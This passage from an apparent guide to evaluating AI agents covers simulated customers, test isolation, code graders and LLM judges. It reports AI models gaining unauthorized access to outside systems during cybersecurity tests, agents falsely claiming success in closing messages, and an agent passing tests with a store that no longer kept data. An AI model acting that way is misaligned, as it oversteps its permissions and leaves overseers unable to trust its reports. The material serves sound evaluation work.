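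The customers simulated by GPT-4o were more cooperative than the human participants and gave more precise details. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. People also used more accusatory language, such as "This is ridiculous". GPT-4o changed its approach more often, for example by politely offering an email address instead. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, so people with their own money at stake may differ from the simulations even more.

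Simulated users can make tasks harder as well as easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped 18 shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer, then gave the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some narrowing of the gap between groups was likely anyway, because the researchers classified each task from only five simulated runs. Even so, a developer cannot estimate an agent's performance with real people by subtracting a fixed amount from its simulated score.

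The errors were also larger for some groups. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated and real success rates at each level of difficulty and found an average error of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by the first group and 39.4% of attempts by the second. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would not discover that some of its real customers were getting worse service.

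Making a simulator sound more human does not reliably make the agent's measured success rate more accurate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several methods against 483 conversations in which people had achieved a 61% success rate. Giving Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite detailed personas made it harder for a judge to distinguish from a person, but increased the error in the agent's success rate from 21 points to 34. The paper's own method reduced the error to 12 points, although with another model it did no better than using no persona. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings, which made some behaviour more human but worsened the match in success rates.

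Developers may not notice a bad simulator even if they test it. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work. Four existing sets of measurements detected at most six of them. None detected a simulated user who favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own measurements detected all ten, but they had also designed the faults. When they applied their measurements to six simulators and 351 real sessions, no simulator was best at both ranking agents and behaving like the original users.

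A practical compromise is to run most tests with simulated customers and repeat a small selection with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend including easy and hard tasks from every area in that selection, then checking whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulated customers. For the shop, 20 conversations with real customers would be too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but they could show that real customers leave out details that the simulated Lind always provides.

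### Keeping tests away from real systems

An agent under test can do whatever its tools and network connection allow. If a shop connected its test agent to the real payment processor, the agent would send real money, and resetting the database afterwards would not bring it back. The shop therefore needs a dummy payment service and email addresses that belong to nobody.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to the test instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a group of transcripts containing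 the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by discounting evidence that the systems were real and by pursuing their tasks recklessly. But it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks partners who run cybersecurity tests to block internet access by default and verify the isolation before every evaluation. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access, and a monitor should stop any run that leaves the permitted area. Testers should also confirm that each task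 is solvable, because an agent that cannot complete a task as intended is more likely to look for a solution outside the test.

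## Grading the result with code

After a trial ends, the evaluation harness turns what the agent left behind into a score. For many tasks, an ordinary program can do this without a language model. Graders for customer-service agents mostly compare databases, and graders for coding agents run unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call part of a program and check what it returns.

### Comparing two databases

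τ-bench and τ²-bench rely mainly on a state check, which works from the task's reference solution. For Maria Lind's refund, the evaluation harness would:

1. save the database as the agent left it;
2. load a fresh copy of the database from before the trial;
3. run the reference solution's calls on the fresh copy, so that it contains one refund of $64 for order 4417;
4. compare the two databases, and pass the trial if they match.

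The agent doesn't have to make the same calls as the reference solution. It can look up the order twice, or identify Lind by name and postal code instead of email, and the databases will still match.

Comparing whole databases also catches unwanted changes. If the agent refunded the kettle and then cancelled another of Lind's orders, the shop's original check would pass the trial, because it reads only the refunds table. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist that tells test designers to check the parts of the state that the task should leave alone as well as those it should change.

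A full comparison can mark a correct run as wrong. A refund row may contain the time and an automatically generated number, which will differ between the agent's run and the reference run, so developers have to ignore these fields or make them identical. Some tasks also have more than one right answer. If the policy allowed either a card refund or store credit and Lind had no preference, the check would have to accept two different databases.

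The state check does not cover what the agent told the customer. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task that required an agent to deliver audio clips. In both, a tool rejected the first attempt. One agent apologized for the error, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and delivered them properly, so both received full marks.

τ-bench partly makes up for this by searching the agent's replies for facts the customer needed. A simple text search is easy to fool, since "I can't refund the $64" also contains "$64". Zhu and colleagues' checklist tells designers to handle negation and to guard against agents that list every possible answer.

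### Running unit tests

SWE-bench builds each task from a problem that a project's developers have already fixed, and grades agents with the tests that came with the fix. An agent's code must make the *fail-to-pass* tests start passing and keep the *pass-to-pass* tests passing.

Suppose the shop's own software has a function that calculates refunds but leaves out the delivery charge. For a $30 lamp with $5 delivery, it returns 30 instead of 35. A fail-to-pass test would call the function with that order and require 35. A pass-to-pass test would use a $30 order with free delivery and require 30.

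The harness applies the agent's patch (its edit to the code) and runs both groups of tests, and the patch must pass all of them. A patch that adds $5 to every refund will pass the lamp test and fail the free-delivery test. But a patch that adds $5 whenever an order has a delivery charge will pass both, and customers who paid $8 for delivery will get too little back. A test with a different delivery charge would catch this error.

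### One check, two kinds of error

A single check can produce both false passes and false fails. Suppose the shop's developers write a new check for Lind's task that requires exactly one new refund for order 4417 and no other change to the database, but they forget to compare the refund amount.

| What the agent did | Check's verdict | Right verdict | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunded $64 | Pass | Pass | None |
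| Announced a refund after the tool returned an error | Fail | Fail | None |
| Refunded $46 | Pass | Fail | False pass |
| Refunded $64 and noted on the order that the kettle was cracked | Fail | Pass | False fail |

Comparing the amount removes the false pass. To remove the false fail, the developers could ignore the notes field, but the check would then accept a note containing Lind's card number. They could instead allow any note without card details, but that check takes more work to write.

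The two errors can cancel out in the total. If the check wrongly passes five trials and wrongly fails five others, the pass rate is right, but the developers will look for faults in the wrong conversations.

### Correct work that fails

The model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers found several faults. The grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed, so the 53-point rise doesn't measure grading error alone. Rounding is easy to handle by accepting answers within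 a stated tolerance or asking for a particular number of decimal places.

False fails can also change which model looks best. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalized models such as Claude that followed the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal received better scores.

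Sometimes it is debatable whether the grader was wrong. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned, and the trial failed the database comparison. A customer would probably call that a false fail, but an airline might say that the agent had exploited a mistake in its policy. The designers have to decide whether to close the loophole or accept the agent's outcome as well.

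### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because the benchmark's tests failed some correct solutions. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

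The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that required details of one particular solution. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so an agent can fix the problem and still fail because the tests can't find the function. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers' original change fixed three separate issues and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

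The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. But even if none of the others has a fault, about 16% of the full 500 problems are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

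Contamination makes unfair tests harder to notice. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model trained on the project's history can therefore pass a test that an equally good programmer who hadn't seen that history would fail.

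OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after the audit that found about 30% of its tasks broken. The audit also found false passes, where the tests covered too little of the requested feature and an incomplete solution could pass. This was the most common complaint about 9.4% of the tasks in OpenAI's human review. An automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

### Failed work that passes

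An agent that does nothing can pass a state check if the right outcome is no change. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

The shop's regression suite has the same weakness. An agent that crashes on startup leaves the refunds table empty, so it passes the tasks with the unidentified caller and the $140 order. For the unidentified caller, the test should also require a failed identity check and a reply that refuses the refund. For the $140 order, it should also require a call to `transfer_to_human`.

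Graders that check only a summary of the work are also easy to satisfy. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, builds a test from a laboratory task. The agent gets a spectrum from graphene, a form of carbon, and has to fit a curve to each peak and report a ratio that indicates how many defects the material has. The Korean forum PyTorchKR reports in *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026) that a script that only read the heights of the peaks, without fitting anything, got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so Ghosh and colleagues added a check on the fitted values for each peak.

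The score also counted different kinds of failure the same way. Of 13 failed trials by one model, gpt-oss-120b, 11 had no results file and two contained a wrong fit. The authors found this difference by reading the transcripts.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shortcuts in Agents' Last Exam, a difficult benchmark in which each task has its own grading program. One task is to assign transactions to customers. Its grader compares five totals but never checks who made each transaction, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another grader accepts a survival analysis in which random numbers have replaced the survival times.

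### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more elaborate false pass involving a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark generated its values from a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the pattern's starting number and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it.

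Krentsel and colleagues identify two problems behind this. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that a database must keep whatever its users put into it, because it seemed too obvious. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.) The tests used predictable values, which real customers would not always supply.

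Krentsel and colleagues recommend both randomizing the test values and adding the missing requirement to the specification. Random values would have caught this program, but the specification would still lack the requirement. Adding the requirement would have left the test values just as predictable.

They also describe an *evaluation gap*, which arises when a program breaks a written requirement under conditions the tests were supposed to cover, and the tests miss it. The shop's check that omitted the amount is an example. A mathematical proof can close this gap by covering every case, but it can't supply a missing requirement or show that the assumed conditions match real ones.

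All three gaps could affect the refund agent. There would be a requirement gap if the shop's policy set no upper limit on refunds and the managers realized only after the agent had paid out several thousand dollars that they wanted a person to approve large ones. A dummy payment service that always responds immediately creates a model gap, because a real one sometimes times out after accepting the request, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) gives an older example of a model gap, which is that trained nurses alone can't adequately test a medical device that patients will use themselves.

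A pass on Lind's task therefore shows only that, in that trial, with that starting database and simulated customer, the agent left a result that met the conditions in the check. To conclude that the agent handles refunds properly, the shop also needs reason to think that the conditions cover what it wants and that the tests resemble its real work. More trials of the same task will show whether the agent passes consistently, but not whether either of those things is true.

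A test can establish much more when a problem has few possible inputs. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a program can try them all and confirm that every answer is right. That test still doesn't measure the circuit's speed or power consumption.

### What maintainers think of passing patches

METR (2026) measured how often patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would satisfy the projects' maintainers. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches written by agents based on five models, including 265 that had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

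The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, which suggests that their decisions varied or that their standards had changed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' scores from the automated tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

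The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and those are false passes by the benchmark's own standard. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Those rejections don't show that the tests were wrong, because such a patch may still fix the problem completely. Krentsel and colleagues cite a narrower measurement, in which 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

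The study's limitations could bias its results in either direction. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers normally get. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier for the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

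METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found false fails, where the tests reject a valid patch, for only one problem. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI examined the problems most likely to have unfair tests, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also have real faults. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also compatible with a false-fail rate as high as about 19%.

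### Testing the grader before the agent

Developers can find many grading errors before they test an agent. They write several submissions whose correct verdict they already know, called control submissions, and run them through the grader. For Lind's refund, these could be:

| Control submission | Expected verdict | What the opposite verdict would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reference solution | Pass | The task can't be solved, or the grader is too strict |
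| A correct refund by another route, with an extra order lookup | Pass | The grader requires one particular method |
| No action at all | Fail | An agent can pass without doing anything |
| The reference solution without the call to `process_refund` | Fail | The grader accepts unfinished work |
| A refund of $46, or of $64 on another order | Fail | The grader doesn't compare the details |
| No refund, but a message saying that there was one | Fail | The grader believes the agent's own account |

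A program can generate many of the wrong submissions needed to test a grader by altering the reference solution. *Screen2Bench* (2026), which turns screen recordings into tests for agents that operate a computer, removes each action from the solution in turn, changes the text typed into a field or picks the next option in a menu. It also submits the final state from every other task. The paper applied these controls to tasks made with a baseline method and found 40 that didn't work properly. In 32 of those 40, the checks accepted at least one wrong result.

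Wrong submissions are most useful when they resemble mistakes a real agent might make. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes one that acts on outdated information and others that retry without checking the result of the first attempt. It also confirms that an agent can't succeed by declaring the task finished at the start.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran control submissions through the official graders of several benchmarks. On τ²-bench, the grader graded every submission correctly on 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On another 33, it rejected a do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, such as a solution with a missing step or one slightly wrong value. It rejected only about half of the near-misses on those tasks.

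The remaining 24 tasks are all airline tasks in which the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of them, so the problem that Zhu and colleagues found in τ-bench was still present in its successor. The grader did not reject a correct solution for differing harmlessly from the reference on any of the 146 tasks.

Carefully written unit tests can also pass incomplete solutions. The tests in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, are meant to accept any implementation that provides the requested feature. Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from each task's reference solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete versions still received full marks.

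A grader that passes these controls can still be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests accepted the developers' fix in all 140 tasks that Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined, and in 138 they consistently rejected both an empty patch and a fix with one line missing (where the researchers could make one). But the developers' fix was the only correct solution among the controls. The Pylint tests that require a function called `get_annotation` would pass this check because the developers' fix contains that function. Finding such faults requires writing a correct solution that works differently.

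The controls can also have gaps. Developers can look for them by deleting one condition from the grader and running all the submissions again. If the shop deletes the comparison of amounts and every verdict stays the same, none of its submissions tests the amount, so it should add the $46 refund.

Graders written by AI also need to be checked. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had coding agents write graders for existing benchmarks without seeing the answers. In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity and record that it had done so. One AI-written grader accepted a run without this record because the conversation included a request for the customer's date of birth. The researchers' own system required the record and rejected the run.

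On Terminal-Bench, however, the graders written by that system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although on 97% of the tasks they rejected an agent that did nothing. A developer who tested these graders only with wrong submissions would have missed how often they reject correct ones.

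## Grading with a language model

Developers use an LLM judge for questions that code handles badly, such as whether the refund agent invented a reason for refusing a refund. One judge can grade many tasks and accept a correct answer in a form nobody expected. It also makes mistakes, which can raise or lower an agent's score.

### What the judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the task's instruction, a rubric (the written criteria for a pass) and evidence about the trial. The evidence can be the transcript, the outcome or both, and some developers add a correct answer for comparison.

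*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten analyses of biological data. Only four have results that allow a plain pass or fail, partly because biologists can reasonably analyse the same data in different ways. The judge, GPT-5.1, receives the expected table of results, the agent's table, the locations of the data, a list of the files the agent produced and the grading prompt. It returns the number of steps the agent completed and an estimate of how many the task needs. It also answers yes or no to whether the agent produced the final file and whether the results match the expected ones.

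For the refund agent, the prompt could contain the shop's policy, the conversation with its tool results, and questions such as whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. The judge would answer each question and give a short reason. Anthropic advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. The shop could send conversations with "Unknown" answers to a person to grade.

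A rubric also limits what a judge can report. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a judge that scored conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization. In 100 test conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, but the automatic quality gate flagged none of the conversations. The judge often detected such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, 114 of its notes described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. The rubric had no category for these faults, so the judge filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. Adding a category would not have made the gate flag them, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule.

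### One judge, several judges, or a judge with tools

Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each criterion instead of a single prompt that covers them all. With a single prompt, a friendly tone might make the judge more lenient about a breach of policy. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into short notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and calls the judge separately for each note. It repeats each call, takes the majority answer, and scores the agent by the share of notes the agent satisfied. The judge reads only the conversation and the tool calls, so developers can use the method without access to the agent's database, but the judge can't check the database's contents.

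In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares two runs of the same task and picks the better one. This helps a developer choose between two versions of an agent, but it doesn't show whether either run succeeded. Judges may also favour the run shown first, so developers should present each pair in both orders. According to *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge may also favour the longer run, or miss a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a wrong value in a call. For example, to test whether a judge catches a wrong value, a developer can copy a correct run of Lind's refund, change $64 to $46 in the copy, and check which run the judge picks.

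Several different models can also vote on each run. Suppose that each of three judges accepts 30% of failed runs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will accept about 22%. If all three believe the same confident messages, the majority will still accept 30%, even though the judges agree perfectly. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, three judges agreed with one another on 94.1% of items, but all three were slightly more lenient than the human annotators. The judges still ranked the agents in the same order as the annotators did, so a shared bias may not distort a comparison much if it affects every agent equally.

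Some judges can use tools. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two systems, VAGEN and ProRe, in which the judge operates the environment to collect evidence. The shop's judge could query the refunds table before accepting that a refund went through. It should have read-only access, because a judge that can call `process_refund` could change the result it is grading. The shop doesn't need a judge for questions that a fixed query can answer.

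### How a judge comes to accept a false report

In the run with the expired card, the agent announced a refund that had failed. A judge given only Lind's request and the final reply can't detect the failure, because both read the same as in a successful run. With the whole transcript, it can find the error message, but it may overlook the message or rely on the agent's summary. If the tool reports success and the payment fails an hour later, the transcript contains no record of the failure.

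In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested the first of these situations by adding faults to correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often because its input was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. The support desk was small and followed a script, so faults in real transcripts are probably harder to find.

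Judges did much worse on longer, messier transcripts in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). Advani collected 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, of which 1,730 had failed the database comparison. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed success in its closing message. Five judges then tried to tell a sample of these false successes from real ones. Advani measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification did not help.

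The wording of the closing message explains much of this. Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing messages as much more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. A simple program trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people could review only 10% of the runs, using that program to pick them would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms, and it needs new examples for each kind of business, so people can use it to choose which conversations to read but not to grade them.

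The results have two limitations. Advani's labels mark cases where the agent claimed success but the database comparison failed, so they can include an agent that issued a refund for the wrong amount. That error is harder to notice than a refund that never happened. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Accuracy on short answers

Two numbers describe a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts. *Sensitivity* (se) is the share of truly successful runs that it accepts, and *specificity* (sp) is the share of truly failed runs that it rejects. A judge that accepts every run has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

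*Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) reports some of the best figures for an automated grader. A data-analysis agent was given 153 questions, each with one number as the answer. A strict program first looked for the correct number in the agent's output. If it found no match, GPT-4o mini picked out the answer the agent seemed to intend, and the grader accepted that answer if it was within 3% of the correct one. The two steps together accepted 70 of the 72 correct answers and none of the 81 wrong ones.

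This worked only if the agent's output contained a clear number. If it didn't, the software asked the agent to reply with the number alone. Without these reminders, the grader would have accepted only 25 of the 72, partly because many of the first replies contained no final number that any grader could find. One person did all the human labeling and could see the automatic grades while doing it, which may have inflated the agreement.

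These figures don't carry over to open-ended work, because the judge only had to find one number, with the correct value and permitted error already fixed. To grade a support conversation or a long session on a desktop computer, a judge has to work out what the instruction requires, find the relevant evidence among many steps, recognise valid alternatives and notice unwanted side effects. It can make mistakes in any of these tasks, and people may also disagree about the right verdict.

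### Accuracy on long runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels for 1,302 runs by agents that used websites. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. One agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent put a box of cereal in the shopping cart without buying it, and the judge credited it with a purchase.

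Rules written in code made the opposite mistake, accepting only 55.9% of the successful runs, partly because they rejected correct answers that were given in full sentences. On one group of tasks, experts judged that an agent based on GPT-4o had succeeded 42.3% of the time. The success rate was 50.0% according to a GPT-4o judge and 25.6% according to the rules.

A judge's precision depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a precision of about 97% when the agent succeeds nine times in ten, but about 26% when it succeeds once in ten. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on the success rate, so they are more useful for correcting a score.

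Wang and colleagues tested judges on 931 runs in phone apps, and the best judge matched human labels on 90.9% of them. Two annotators had agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences. The best judge had a simple design that read the instruction, the actions and up to 48 screenshots, and more elaborate designs did not reliably beat it. Showing a judge only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. In the hardest cases, one model mostly rejected good runs and another mostly accepted bad ones.

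*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) has the longest runs. People recorded themselves doing pairs of similar desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong task. In one, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person had drawn a pentagon and then coloured and exported it exactly as requested. A judge that checked only for signs of a finished job would accept this recording.

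The table gives results for the harder part of that benchmark, with Zheng and Hsu's result for comparison. The last column gives the calculated success rate that each judge would report if half of the runs had succeeded.

| Judge and material | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported success if the true rate is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini with a strict program, single numbers (Zheng and Hsu) | 97% | 100% | 49% |
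| GPT-5.5 with tools, desktop recordings (*AgentHorizon*) | 71.8% | 90.0% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, same recordings | 76.7% | 75.4% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools, same recordings | 93.8% | 61.5% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen have similar average accuracy, at 80.9% and 77.6%, but the success rates calculated from their verdicts would differ by 25 points. Claude Opus 4.7 would get about a quarter of its verdicts wrong, but the resulting success rate would be almost exactly right because its false passes and false failures nearly cancel out.

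Tools let these judges open screenshots they choose and search the action log, but not access the live applications. With tools, GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, while Qwen's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The software around the model also changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

The harder part of the benchmark contains the recordings that three other models often misjudged, so low scores there are partly by design. On the easier part, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6%. All the recordings show people completing coherent tasks, and none includes a crash, an endless loop or an agent that falsely announces success.

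### Correcting the score

A developer who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the success rate it reports. The judge accepts a share se of the true successes and a share 1 − sp of the true failures, so:

observed rate = se × true rate + (1 − sp) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

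Suppose the refund agent truly succeeds in 50% of conversations, and the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The judge correctly accepts 47.5% of all conversations and wrongly accepts another 15%, so the measured success rate is 62.5%. The formula gives (0.625 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50.

This judge overstates the agent's success rate when the true rate is below about 86% and understates it when the true rate is above that. If the agent succeeded 95% of the time, the judge would report about 92%, because it would wrongly reject more conversations than it wrongly accepted.

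Now suppose the developers edit the agent's prompt, and the new version issues no more correct refunds but closes every conversation more confidently. The judge's specificity falls to 0.50, so it wrongly accepts 25% of all conversations, and the measured success rate rises ten points to 72.5%. A fall in specificity of that size is plausible. In a small test by Advani, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

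Correcting with the old specificity of 0.70 makes the error worse. The formula turns 72.5% into about 65%, so the false gain grows from 10 points to 15. With the new specificity of 0.50, the formula gives 50% again.

The formula also requires that the judge's verdicts carry some information. If a judge passes everything, se + sp − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined, because the true defect rate can't be estimated from a judge that never reports a defect. Zhang, Wang and Lei had this problem with their ordering agent.

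### Calibrating on human labels

Developers estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by *calibration*. People label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge then grades the same transcripts with the prompt it uses in the tests, and the developers count how many successes it accepted and how many failures it rejected.

The estimates also add uncertainty. Suppose the shop has labels for 100 successful and 100 failed conversations, and the judge grades another 1,000. The raw score of 62.5% has a margin of about 3 points either way, a range that excludes the true rate of 50%. The corrected score is centred on 50%, with a margin of about 9 points. Grading more conversations with the judge would reduce that margin only to about 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

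If people labelled 200 randomly chosen test conversations and counted the successes, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. In this example, the shop would get a better estimate without the judge, with the same amount of human labelling. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge has to be right about 85% of the time to be worth using for this purpose, if the true success rate is 50% and the judge is equally good at accepting successes and rejecting failures. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

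The labelled set also needs enough failures. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, 200 randomly chosen conversations will contain only about ten failures, so changing one verdict on a failure will move the estimated specificity by about ten points. The shop can add failures from earlier tests or deliberately break some runs, but those failures may be easier or harder to recognise than the current agent's mistakes.

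### When the agent or the judge changes

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled runs as on the test runs. If so, developers could label one set of transcripts and use it for every version of an agent. The refund example shows how the assumption can fail, and it is more likely to fail when developers tune an agent to raise its judge's score.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of a judge misranking two models on exam questions. Gemma 3's accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration increased the deficit to 33.0 points, and the smallest deficit in the 95% interval was 19.4 points. Calibrating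 each model separately gave a difference close to zero, but with an interval more than 100 points wide.

The calculation divides by se + sp − 1, where se is the judge's sensitivity and sp is its specificity. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and Fiedler recommends reporting it as a warning sign. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so small calibration errors became very large errors in the result.

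Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It starts from the success rate people found in a labelled sample of the same model's answers, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's score on all the answers and its score on that sample. The method gives this adjustment little weight if the judge is poor. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The method relies on the sample resembling the rest of the answers, so the shop would have to draw new conversations at random from each version of its agent it wanted to measure.

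If the shop changes the judge's model or prompt, it can recalculate both rates by running the new judge on transcripts that people have already labelled. If it changes the agent, people have to label some of the new agent's transcripts, because the old ones can't show how the new agent's wording will affect the judge's grades.

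## Checking the steps as well as the result

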